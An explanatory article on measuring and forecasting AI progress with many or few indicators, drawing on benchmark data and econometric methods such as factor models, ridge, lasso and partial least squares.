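# Tracking AI Progress with Many Indicators or Few

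## What counts as an indicator of AI progress, and what makes one set better than another?

An indicator of AI progress is a series of measurements that people follow because they think it reflects how artificial intelligence is advancing. Examples include test scores, company spending on data centres and the share of firms that use AI. Researchers, forecasters and governments usually follow a set of indicators, and some combine the set into a composite index, a single number computed by a stated rule. How large the set should be is an open question. Economists have faced it for decades, with more than a hundred monthly series to choose from. People who track AI now face a similar question, with dozens of tests and a growing supply of data on spending and adoption.

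What counts as an indicator and which set is better both depend on the target, meaning the quantity someone wants to measure or predict. A set that works well for one target can be nearly worthless for another.

### Scores, inputs and uses

Benchmark scores record how well AI models do on a fixed collection of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on AI, has tested models on the strategy video game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. A benchmark with scores that high is close to saturation, meaning that the best models do so well that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that models of widely different capability get similar scores near 0% as well as near 100%. The time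 horizon instead measures how long a task, in skilled-human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series of time horizons.

Inputs are what developers put into AI, chiefly money and training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. It is hard to say how much of such spending to attribute to AI. In an older interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Ray Perrault, a co-creator of the university's AI Index, gave the example of a self-driving car, which depends on AI even though AI is a small part of its cost.

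The remaining family covers uses, such as adoption and revenue. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the share answering yes among firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. For businesses of all sizes, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 24.6% in early autumn, compared with 17.3% in November 2025. Revenue looks more reliable than survey answers but has the same boundary problem as spending. Perrault remarked that nobody really knew how much of Google's revenue came from AI.

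### Correlation, noise and common factors

Two indicators are correlated when models (or months) with high values on one tend to have high values on the other. Correlation is usually measured on a scale from 1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exact reversal). Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, using rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, though the page's description of its method swaps these two figures.

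Noise is variation in a measurement that has nothing to do with the quantity of interest. For example, a model that answers the same questions twice may get different scores. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise, but it doesn't remove differences caused by how two teams run the test. Anthropic claimed that a version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model released in October 2024 scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Epoch AI obtained a mean of 55% over 16 runs, give or take 3 points. More runs would have reduced the 3-point uncertainty but not the 10-point gap, which Epoch AI attributed to evaluation settings.

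A common factor is an unobserved quantity that moves many indicators at once. If one existed for AI models, it would explain why scores in mathematics and coding rise together, and each score would be a noisy measure of it. The correlations alone do not establish what the factor is, or even that it is a single ability. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that developers might be working on every domain at the same time. The correlations also depend on the period the data covers. Models released years apart rank in much the same order on almost any test, so benchmarks with results from 2019 to 2025 will correlate strongly with each other, but they can still rank this month's releases differently.

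### Four jobs, four measures of success

People use indicator sets for at least four purposes: to rank models, measure the rate of progress, forecast a later event, and give early warning of an acceleration. Each purpose requires a different test of a set's quality.

For ranking, a better set is one whose order agrees more closely with a reference order, such as the judgement of users or results on tasks that the set does not contain. The standard measure is Spearman's rank correlation. With $n$ models and no ties it equals

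$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. It treats the whole list alike, which can mislead anyone who cares mostly about the top. If two lists of 20 models differ only in swapping first and second place, the formula gives 0.998, a nearly perfect score for a list with the wrong leader.

For measuring the rate of AI progress, a better set of indicators is one that estimates the trend more accurately. A set can do this even if it gets the level wrong. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes this argument for benchmarks, which can be informative about the speed of change even when they miss important parts of real-world performance. Spending data show the same pattern. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion for the quarter, while Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, reports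 $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. The totals differ by billions, but the growth rates are 84% and 83%. An error that changes over time, however, distorts the trend. In November 2025 the Census Bureau widened its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. About 12% of large firms answered yes in September 2025, and about 30% did in February under the new wording. Joining the two series would show a surge in adoption that came at least partly from the change in the question.

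Nobody observes the true rate of AI progress, so analysts judge an estimated trend by the width of its error band or by testing the method on simulated data where they know the answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale and estimated that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The 95% interval ran from 0.45 to 0.67, too wide to separate a true rate of 0.50 from one of 0.60. Whether that is precise enough depends on the use. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, sets a threshold at double the baseline rate of progress, meaning two years' worth of progress in one. If a normal year multiplied effective training scale by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by about 81.

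For forecasting, the measure is out-of-sample error, the size of a model's mistakes on data not used to fit it. A common version is the square root of the average squared error, which counts one large miss more heavily than several small ones. Ho and colleagues ran a small test of this type. They fitted a straight line to the results available at the start of September 2024 and compared it with the following year's results, which were slightly higher than the line predicted. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had arrived in the meantime. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by choosing a date just before that change, but a single date gives little evidence about typical error. Their forecast from late 2025, which can't be scored for another two years, puts the best models at about 4.4 units in October 2028, against 2.65 for GPT-5. They translate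 the 4.4 into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30.

A more sensitive alarm has a shorter detection delay, the time between the real change and the alarm, but raises more false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress that suddenly doubled in speed, and with moderate noise their method detected the change within two to three months. In simulations with no acceleration, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If real accelerations occurred in one window out of five and the method caught every one, a 38% false-alarm rate would mean that only about 40% of its alarms were right. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other evidence, as a prompt for further investigation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly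 warns against treating AI indicators in general as trip wires that set off a response automatically.

Economics has a longer record here, because recessions have official dates to check alarms against. Michaillat (2025), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, filtered and combined two US series, the unemployment rate and the job vacancy rate, in 95,832 ways and found 1,028 versions that made no mistakes over 1929–2025. To choose among versions that fit the past equally well, he repeatedly cut off the data at an earlier date, let competing selection rules pick a version, and scored each pick on the next episode. On the six recessions since 1978, the procedure gave its first warning an average of 5.2 months before the official announcement, with one false alarm, in 2023–2024. The rules that picked the version with the earliest first warnings in the past did worst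 on new episodes. This is evidence about a detection method that had 15 recessions to learn from, and there have not been 15 AI accelerations.

A public leaderboard can rank models precisely by user preference and still be a poor measure of the rate of progress. On Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, tied for third place with 1504 points, give or take 3, on nearly 80,000 votes. The leader, Gemini 4 Argon, had 1525. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 21-point lead means winning about 53% of direct comparisons. Taken as a measure of the rate of progress, the ratings would suggest that almost nothing had changed in eight months, even though models learned to win at Slay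 the Spire that same year. Presumably most questions people ask on the site do not need the newer models' added capabilities.

### The case for many and the case for few

A large set of indicators can reduce noise. If nine indicators have independent errors of equal size, the typical error of their average is a third of the typical error of any one of them. A large set also covers more skills. Jack Clark, another creator of the AI Index, warned in the Stanford interview that a single performance score is likely to be wrong in some way, and gave the example of a facial recognition system that does well overall but badly on one group of people. A composite also remains useful as long as some of its benchmarks are unsaturated, whereas a tracker who relies on one test must start again when models master it. However, the indicators' errors may not be independent. Developers can tune their models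 to well-known benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges of its own index, and averaging does not remove an error that inflates every score at once.

Those who prefer a few indicators answer that someone has to check each one. When Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it graded one as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge the other four. A small set is also easier to understand. Michaillat could explain why he chose each of his two series: statisticians barely revise them, they come from separate sources, and theory predicts that they move in opposite directions in a recession. A few indicators can also be chosen to fit the question. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far AI has actually automated AI research, and propose measures aimed at that question, such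 as the share of research spending that goes to capital. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI went further towards a single number and proposed pacing AI development by pretraining perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. But a narrow question can still require many indicators. Epoch AI wants a comprehensive suite of benchmarks for automated AI research because the work draws on many abilities.

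### How many indicators, what weights, how many summaries

Part of the dispute between "many" and "few" comes from running together three separate choices. Take the simplest composite index, a weighted sum of $N$ indicators:

$$I = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Nx_N.$$

The tracker makes three separate decisions: how many indicators to collect ($N$), what weights to give them ($w$), and how many different sums to report.

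A panel of 50 indicators behaves like a small set if three of them carry nearly all the weight. Weights can also shift unintentionally. In the method of Ho and colleagues, splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its influence, even though the questions are the same. Likewise, adding a fourth coding test to an index that already has three shifts the index towards coding.

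A large set of indicators can be summarised in one score or several. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks behind one general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Epoch also computes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The choice of summary can change which model leads. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. The OECD reports no overall number and describes AI on nine indicators, each with a five-level scale. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* summarises benchmark results on four axes of skill. Extra summaries preserve differences that a single number hides, but each rests on less data. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results to give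 a model a general score, but only two for a score in mathematics or software engineering.

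## How are many correlated series turned into one forecast?

The obvious way to forecast from many indicators is to put them all into one regression, which gives each indicator a weight. The usual method, ordinary least squares, sets the weights to minimize the sum of the squared errors in predicting the target's past values. It works well with a handful of indicators and a long record, but it fails as the number of indicators approaches the number of observations.

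### Why ordinary regression fails

Every weight is an estimate from the same limited record, and the error in each one carries over into the forecast. Suppose that the predictors follow a normal distribution and that the noise in the target is independent from one period to the next. Estimating $N$ weights from $T$ observations then multiplies the expected squared error of a forecast by

$$1 + \frac{N}{T-N-1},$$

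compared with a forecast that uses the true weights. With ten years of monthly data ($T = 120$), ten predictors add 9% to the squared error, 60 double it, and 100 make it more than six times as large. With more than 120 predictors, infinitely many sets of weights fit the past perfectly, and least squares offers no reason to prefer one of them.

Correlation between the predictors makes the individual weights even less reliable. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each estimated weight is about ten times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The data may be enough to estimate the sum of the two weights quite well but give little information on how to split it, so a regression can easily give one predictor a large positive weight and the other a large negative one. This does little harm while the two predictors move together, but the forecast can be very wrong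 when they diverge.

Economists have two main ways to forecast from many correlated predictors. They replace the predictors with a few summaries, or they keep them all and penalise large weights.

### The factor model and the two-step forecast

Summaries can stand in for a whole panel (a set of indicators observed over the same period) if a few common factors account for most of what the indicators share. The factor model writes this assumption as

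$$x_{it} = \lambda_i f_t + e_{it}.$$

Here $x_{it}$ is the value of indicator $i$ in period $t$, and $f_t$ is the factor's value in that period. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the indicator responds to the factor, and the idiosyncratic error $e_{it}$ is the part of $x_{it}$ that the factor does not explain. Analysts usually standardise the indicators first, so that each has mean zero and variance one. If the factor also has variance one and the idiosyncratic errors are unrelated, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. With several factors, $\lambda_i f_t$ becomes a sum with one term per factor.

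The economists James Stock and Mark Watson turned this model into a forecasting method in two papers published in 2002. The procedure, as described by Stock and Watson in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, has two steps. The first is to estimate the factors by principal components, which are the factors and loadings that make the sum of all the squared idiosyncratic errors as small as possible. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the indicators that captures the most variance, and each later component captures the most of what remains. The second step is an ordinary regression of the target, $h$ periods ahead, on the estimated factors and often on the target's own current and past values:

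$$\hat y_{t+h} = \hat\alpha + \hat\beta \hat f_t + \hat\gamma y_t.$$

This regression has only a few coefficients to estimate, no matter how many indicators went into the factors. The first step does not use the target.

If an analyst knew the loadings, she could estimate the factor in each period from that period's indicators, and more indicators would improve the estimate. If she knew the factor, she could estimate each indicator's loading from its history, and a longer history would improve the estimate. Since she knows neither, she needs both many indicators and many periods. Stock and Watson's companion paper, *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, proves that as both numbers grow, her forecast converges to the one she would make if she could observe the factors. This holds even if the indicators far outnumber the periods, a case in which least squares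 breaks down. The idiosyncratic errors may be mildly correlated, as those of two measures of the money supply would be, but not so correlated that they amount to another factor.

### How well it worked on US data

Stock and Watson tested the method on 215 monthly US series from 1959 to 1998, including production, employment, housing, share prices, interest rates and wages. They took logarithms where appropriate, converted most series to monthly changes, and removed extreme values. Where some series had gaps, they filled them with values implied by the current factor estimates, estimated the factors again, and repeated both steps until the estimates stabilized.

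They forecast four measures of real activity and four price indexes at horizons of 6, 12 and 24 months. Each month, starting in January 1970, they re-estimated everything using only earlier data and compared the forecast with the outcome. The main benchmark was an autoregression, which forecasts a series from its own past. A tougher benchmark added a short list of leading indicators, 11 for real activity and eight for prices, which economists had picked for their forecasting record.

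The table gives the average squared error at 12 months as a fraction of the autoregression's error, so lower is better. All the factor forecasts could also use the target's own past. In the "automatic" column, a statistical criterion was used to choose the number of factors and lags each month.

| Target | Leading indicators | Factors, automatic | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.86 | 0.57 | 1.06 | 0.63 |
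| Personal income | 0.97 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| Consumer prices | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Consumption deflator | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Consumer prices without food and energy | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Producer prices | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

For industrial production, a ratio of 0.57 means that the typical error fell from 4.9 percentage points of annual growth to about 3.7. At 24 months, the leading-indicator model did worse than the autoregression on all four measures of real activity, while the automatic factor forecasts had ratios between 0.57 and 0.82. The leading-indicator model did much better at six months, and on employment it clearly beat the factor forecasts, with a ratio of 0.75 against their 0.94.

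These ratios are imprecise. The standard error of the 0.57 is 0.27, so the gain is only about 1.6 standard errors. A second test gives stronger support. When Stock and Watson combined the factor forecast of industrial production with the autoregression, the best-fitting weight on the factor forecast was 0.76, with a standard error of 0.13. The factors evidently contained information that the series' own past did not, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. The test used revised figures from 1999, which gave the factor forecast an advantage because they were better than anything a forecaster had at the time. The rival leading-indicator forecast also had an advantage, because the researchers had chosen its indicators partly for their success over the same decades.

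The first factor, which mainly reflected output and employment, captured the most variance in the panel (14%) but on its own gave almost no improvement in forecasts of real activity. Nearly all the gain came from adding the second factor, which reflected interest-rate spreads, unemployment and the use of industrial capacity, even though it captured only about 9% of the variance.

For the price forecasts, by contrast, one factor was enough, but including the target's own past values was essential. Without them, the automatic factor forecast had an error ratio of 1.30 for consumer prices and 2.40 for producer prices.

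### Ridge, lasso and priors

Shrinkage keeps all the predictors in the regression and pulls their weights towards zero. Instead of minimising only the squared errors, the analyst minimises the squared errors plus a penalty. Ridge regression adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a number $\nu$ that sets the strength of the penalty:

$$\sum_t \Big(y_{t+h} - \sum_i \beta_i x_{it}\Big)^2 + \nu \sum_i \beta_i^2.$$

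Lasso regression replaces the last term with $\nu \sum_i |\beta_i|$, the sum of the absolute weights.

With uncorrelated predictors, ridge multiplies each least-squares weight by a fraction, while lasso moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. If least squares gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, a ridge penalty that halves them gives 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, while a lasso penalty that subtracts 0.2 gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Ridge therefore produces a dense model, with some weight on every predictor, and lasso produces a sparse one, with weight on only some of them.

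Both penalties bias the weights by design, but they also make the weights vary less from one sample to another, which usually reduces the total error when there are many predictors. Ridge also has a unique solution when there are more predictors than observations, because the penalty favours smaller weights when several sets fit the past equally well.

In Bayesian terms, the penalty expresses a prior, a belief about the weights before seeing the data. De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, explain which prior corresponds to which penalty. A bell-shaped prior centred on zero leads to ridge, with $\nu$ equal to the variance of the noise divided by the prior variance of the weights, so the penalty is heavier when the forecaster expects smaller weights or has noisier data. A double-exponential prior, with a sharp peak at zero and thicker tails,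 leads to lasso if the forecaster uses the most probable weights. Averaging over all plausible weights under the same prior would not produce exact zeros.

*Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, by Stock and Watson, gives a single shrinkage formula that describes several other methods when the predictors are uncorrelated, as principal components are. These methods are pretests (which drop predictors without a statistically significant effect), Bayesian model averaging, empirical Bayes methods (which estimate the prior from the data) and bagging (which averages forecasts fitted to resampled data).

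### How ridge relates to principal components

Component regression and ridge look like different approaches, but both can be written as a weighted sum over principal components:

$$\hat y = \sum_j w_j \hat\alpha_j \hat f_j.$$

Here $\hat\alpha_j$ is the least-squares coefficient on component $j$, and $w_j$ is the share of it that the method keeps. Least squares keeps everything, so every $w_j$ is 1. Component regression sets $w_j$ to 1 for the leading components and 0 for the rest. For ridge,

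$$w_j = \frac{d_j}{d_j + k},$$

where $d_j$ is the variance of component $j$ before rescaling (its eigenvalue) and $k$ is the penalty $\nu$ divided by the number of observations.

Three standardised series with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair have a total variance of 3. The first principal component is proportional to their average and has an eigenvalue of $1 + 2 \times 0.8 = 2.6$, or 87% of the total variance. The other two components describe differences between the series and have eigenvalues of $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ each. A ridge penalty of $k = 0.5$ keeps $2.6/3.1 = 84\%$ of the coefficient on the first component and $0.2/0.7 = 29\%$ of the coefficients on the other two.

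| Component | Eigenvalue | Least squares keeps | One-component regression keeps | Ridge keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.6 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Second | 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| Third | 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 29% |

Component regression keeps some components of the series and drops the rest, while ridge regression keeps them all but shrinks the weaker ones more. Dropping components works better if the differences between the series are pure noise. If those differences contain a little information about the target, ridge can use some of it.

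The right penalty depends on the size of the panel. With 30 series instead of three, and the same correlations, the first eigenvalue rises to 24.2 while the other 29 stay at 0.2. The old penalty of 0.5 would keep 98% of the first coefficient, but also 29% of each of the other 29, and their errors would add up. Raising the penalty tenfold, in line with the number of series, keeps 83% of the first and only 4% of each of the others. De Mol and colleagues proved more generally that the penalty has to grow with the panel when the panel has a factor structure, and that ridge forecasts then converge on the best available forecast, as component forecasts do.

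De Mol and colleagues also compared the methods on 131 monthly US series, forecasting industrial production and consumer price inflation 12 months ahead for 1970–2002. Each forecast used the previous ten years of data, so there were more predictors than months and least squares was impossible. Ridge worked well with penalties $\nu$ between half and ten times the number of series, or roughly 66 to 1,310. Lasso worked well when it kept between five and 25 series, though the series it chose changed over time. At their best settings, ridge, lasso and principal components had similar errors and highly correlated forecasts. De Mol and colleagues' explanation is that the series are so strongly correlated that a few well-chosen ones can stand in for the common factors.

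The methods also failed in the same period. Principal components forecast much better than a naive random walk before 1985, but worse in 1985–2002. Ridge lost its advantage too, apart from a slight one for inflation at moderate penalties. Stock and Watson's test period ended in 1998 and included the volatile 1970s, so its average results may depend a good deal on the early years. The two tests used different panels and benchmarks, so this reading is plausible but not established. In any case, the choice between components and shrinkage mattered less than whether the target was predictable at all in a given period.

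### Factors that take account of the target

Principal components summarise the panel, but the best summary may be a poor predictor. Groen and Kapetanios (2008), in *Revisiting Useful Approaches to Data-Rich Macroeconomic Forecasting*, credit Boivin and Ng with pointing out that other factors in a large panel can dominate the one with forecasting power. Stock and Watson's results for real activity are a mild case, in which the second factor was the useful one.

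Suppose a panel has ten standardised indicators. Eight load 0.9 on factor A, two load 0.9 on factor B, and the factors are unrelated. The target depends only on B. The first principal component explains 67% of the panel's variance but reflects only A, so it is useless for the forecast. The second explains 18% and reflects B. An analyst who keeps two components will include the useful one, but in a panel of 200 indicators the useful component might be the tenth or the twentieth. Ridge regression has a related weakness, because it shrinks low-variance components the most, regardless of how much they contribute to the forecast.

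Partial least squares avoids this by using the target to build the factors. Groen and Kapetanios describe a simple version:

1. Compute the covariance of each standardised indicator with the target.
2. Use these covariances as weights, and add up the weighted indicators to form a factor.
3. Regress the target and every indicator on this factor, and keep only the parts that it does not explain.
4. Repeat the procedure on those remainders until there are enough factors, then regress the target on them.

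In the example, the eight indicators that follow A have zero covariance with the target, so the first factor consists only of the two that follow B.

A second remedy, from Kelly and Pruitt (2015) in *The three-pass regression filter*, uses three rounds of ordinary regressions. In its simplest form, the first pass regresses each indicator separately on the target over time, which gives a slope showing how closely the indicator follows the target. For each period, the second pass regresses the values of all the indicators on those slopes, which gives an estimate of the target-relevant factor in that period. The third pass regresses the future target on this factor. An analyst can replace the target in the first pass with other variables that theory suggests. She has to specify only how many factors drive the target, which may be far fewer than the number that drive the panel. The filter includes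 partial least squares as a special case.

Target-aware factors can fit the past closely in a short sample by using coincidences. An indicator unrelated to the target will still usually correlate with it by chance, and both methods will give it some weight. With 25 observations, this correlation is typically about 0.2 in either direction. With 480 observations, it is typically below 0.05.

The evidence from long samples is favourable. Groen and Kapetanios applied principal components, partial least squares and Bayesian ridge regression to a large monthly US panel over several subperiods, and the last two usually had the lowest out-of-sample errors. Their theory helps explain why. If strong common factors drive the panel and the target depends slightly on many indicators, all three methods approach the same forecast as the data grow. If the common factors are weak, principal components cannot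 separate them from the errors specific to each series, while the other two methods can still work. If the target depends directly on a handful of indicators, including the parts of them that no factor explains, principal components regression never reaches the best possible forecast, however large the panel. Stock and Watson's price forecasts fit this last case, since they needed past inflation alongside the factor.

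All of these methods assume a linear relationship between factors and target. *Sufficient Forecasting Using Factor Models* (Fan, Xue and Yao, 2015) relaxes this assumption. Its method estimates factors by principal components, groups periods by the value of the target that followed, and finds the combinations of factors whose averages differ most between groups. It then fits a flexible curve relating those combinations to the target. This improved on linear forecasts in simulations and for US macroeconomic series. *Kernel Three Pass Regression Filter* (Jat and Padha, 2024) similarly extends Kelly and Pruitt's method to nonlinear relationships. But a flexible curve takes more data to estimate than a straight line, so these extensions are least useful for short series.

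### Long series and stable loadings

Stock and Watson used simulations to see how much data is needed for component forecasts. They scored each forecast by how closely it matched one made with the true factors, where 1 is a perfect match. With 250 indicators, 100 periods and five factors, the score was 0.96. With 50 indicators and 25 periods, it was 0.90 for two factors and 0.65 for five. With 50 indicators and 50 periods, it was 0.93 for two factors and 0.82 for five.

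Those figures assume that the analyst knows the number of factors. When the simulations estimated it from 25 periods, the score for five factors ranged from 0.35 to 0.66, depending on the estimation rule. In a simulation with two true factors, one rule that could choose up to ten chose too many and scored 0.28. Even these scores make short samples look better than they are, because they count only the loss from not observing the factors. With 25 periods, a forecast that used the true factors would also suffer from poorly estimated coefficients.

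Loadings must also be fairly stable. In theory, component forecasts tolerate small shifts in the loadings if the shifts are largely unrelated across indicators. The theory assumes that the loadings of many indicators do not shift by large amounts at the same time. In the simulations with 100 periods, moderate drift lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.93, and stronger drift lowered it to 0.89. When Stock and Watson combined strong drift with persistent factors, correlated errors, irrelevant series and uncertainty about the number of factors, the score fell below 0.6.

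Most AI series fall well short of these requirements. Stock and Watson's economic panel covered 480 months. By September 2026, a monthly AI indicator that began in January 2023 had 45 observations, and a quarterly spending series that began in 2020 had 27. The US Census Bureau has only about two dozen comparable readings on AI use since it changed the wording of its question. Forecasting a year ahead leaves even less data to work with. Forty-five months provide 33 pairs of a starting month and an outcome 12 months later, and no more than three of those 12-month spans can be chosen without overlap.

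Benchmark panels, such as the one Ho and colleagues used, look larger because they contain many models. The additional models can help estimate how benchmarks relate to each other, but models released in the same month add little information about change over time.

Strong trends are also a problem, because the theory of component forecasts excludes factors that trend without limit. This is one reason analysts convert economic series to monthly changes. Spending, adoption and the best benchmark scores have all been rising, so a component extracted from their levels will mostly reflect the passage of time, and a forecast from it will do little more than extend the trend. Converting the series to changes removes the shared trend but leaves them noisier and one observation shorter.

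An AI benchmark's loading falls predictably towards zero as the benchmark saturates, and benchmarks of similar difficulty tend to saturate at about the same time. A new training method can also change many loadings at once by raising scores in mathematics and coding far more than in other areas.

With two dozen observations, the simplest versions of these methods are the safest. An analyst can standardise the indicators, take their unweighted average and regress the target on it, which leaves a single slope to estimate. In the example of three equally correlated series, this gives the same forecast as the first principal component. But when the loadings differ, the average gives an uninformative indicator as much weight as an informative one.

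## When does adding series make a forecast worse?

Averaging cancels independent errors but not errors that indicators share, which limits how much a larger set can help. Adding series can even make a forecast worse if they are much noisier than the rest or repeat errors already in the set.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Suppose that $N$ indicators measure the same quantity, that each has an error with variance 1, and that any two of the errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum of the errors is the total of $N$ variances, each equal to 1, and $N(N-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho$. Turning the sum into an average divides this total by $N^2$, so the error variance of the average is

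$$\frac{N + N(N-1)\rho}{N^2} = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}.$$

The second term shrinks as the set grows, but the first does not. With independent errors ($\rho = 0$), going from five indicators to 40 cuts the error variance from 0.20 to 0.025. With $\rho = 0.3$, the same increase cuts it only from 0.44 to 0.32, and adding more indicators can't bring it below 0.30.

In this formula an extra indicator never does harm, because all the indicators are equally good and equally related to each other. Indicators in real panels vary in both respects. *Are more data always better for factor analysis?* (Boivin and Ng 2006, first circulated in 2003) uses two simple cases to show why this variation matters.

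The first case is when the added indicators are noisier than the existing ones. The unweighted average of ten indicators with independent errors of variance 1 has an error variance of 0.10. Adding ten more with variance 4 raises that to 0.125. A single added indicator makes the average worse if its error variance is more than about twice that of the others.

The second case is duplicating only some of the series, which gives them too much weight. Five independent indicators give an error variance of 0.20, but if an analyst adds five copies of the first one, that indicator gets 60% of the weight and the error variance doubles to 0.40. Including every series twice changes nothing, because the copies have the same errors as the originals and can't cancel them.

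Economists often add series that nearly duplicate the ones they already have. They start with the main series in each category, such as total industrial production, and then add finer breakdowns of that series. The breakdowns tend to be noisier than the total, and their errors tend to resemble each other.

Principal components do not solve this problem, because they give the most weight to series that move together, whether the cause is a common factor or a shared error. Adding many series from one category can also make the idiosyncratic errors more strongly correlated than the theory behind the method allows.

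### Noisy series and swamped factors in simulations

Boivin and Ng cite Watson's 2000 finding that adding series beyond about 50 reduced forecast errors much less than earlier additions had. They ran two sets of simulations to test whether further series could also make forecasts worse.

In the first, Boivin and Ng generated panels of series from one to three common factors. Each panel had 20 to 60 "clean" series with independent errors, up to 15 series with larger independent errors, and up to 60 series whose errors were correlated with those of some of the clean series. They simulated each of 12,150 combinations of settings 1,000 times. They scored how much of the true factors' variation the estimated factors captured, from 0 to 1, and fitted a regression to the scores to separate the effects of the different kinds of series.

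Starting from 20 clean series, adding another clean one raised the score by about 0.006, other things being equal. The first few series with correlated errors each lowered it by about 0.005, even though their errors were no larger than those of the clean series. Noisy series raised the score at first, but Boivin and Ng's fitted curve peaks at about 11 of them, so each one after the eleventh lowered it. Boivin and Ng put the turning point at around 22, but that is where the curve returns to its starting level, and it lies outside the range they simulated.

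The second set of simulations was about a different problem and had no correlation between the errors. Two factors, A and B, drove the series. One target depended only on A and the other only on B, and the two were equally predictable. Boivin and Ng call a panel "oversampled" when it contains much more information about one factor than about the other.

The table shows results for the target that depends on B. The error is the squared gap between the forecast and the ideal forecast, as a fraction of the ideal forecast's variation. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error around 1 means the forecast is useless.

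| Panel | Series | Error with one factor | Error with two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series that follow B | 20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| The same, plus 20 that follow A | 40 | 1.07 | 0.30 |
| The same, plus 60 that follow A and B weakly | 100 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| The same, plus 40 of pure noise | 140 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

If an analyst keeps only one factor, adding 20 series makes a good forecast useless. The new series follow A more closely than the old ones follow B, so the first estimated factor now reflects A instead of B, as in the previous section's ten-indicator example.

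In this experiment, the extra series cause serious harm only when the analyst keeps too few factors. With two factors the harm disappears, and the 100-series panel does better than the 20 specialised series. Even the 40 series of pure noise do almost no damage. Boivin and Ng instead emphasise that 40 informative series recover the two factors nearly as well as 100 do, with scores of 0.944 and 0.955.

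With real data, the forecaster does not know how many factors to keep. Statistical criteria estimate how many factors the panel contains, which may differ from the number she needs to predict one target. Keeping extra factors to be safe makes the forecast less precise.

### Screening 147 US series

Boivin and Ng then examined 147 monthly US series from 1959 to 1998, the part of Stock and Watson's panel that had no gaps. These data had all the features that caused problems in the simulations. The panel included 25 series on employment and hours but only five on consumption. Six common factors explained 80% of the variance of one employment series but 5% of the variance of one output series. Even after removing these factors, Boivin and Ng found that 115 of the 147 series had errors with correlations above 0.5 with those of another series. The errors of two share-price indexes had a correlation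 of 0.99.

They tried three kinds of remedy. One was screening, or choosing which series to keep by a stated rule. For each series, they found the partner whose error was most correlated with its own, and dropped that partner. When two series were each other's closest partner, they kept the one that the factors explained better. This left 71 series. Dropping the second-closest partners as well left 33.

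Another remedy was to keep all 147 series but give less weight either to those with large errors or to those whose errors were strongly related to those of other series. The last approach was to split the panel into 60 "real" series (such as output, employment and sales), 46 "nominal" series (prices, interest rates, exchange rates and money) and 41 "volatile" series (housing, inventories, orders and share prices), and extract factors from each group separately.

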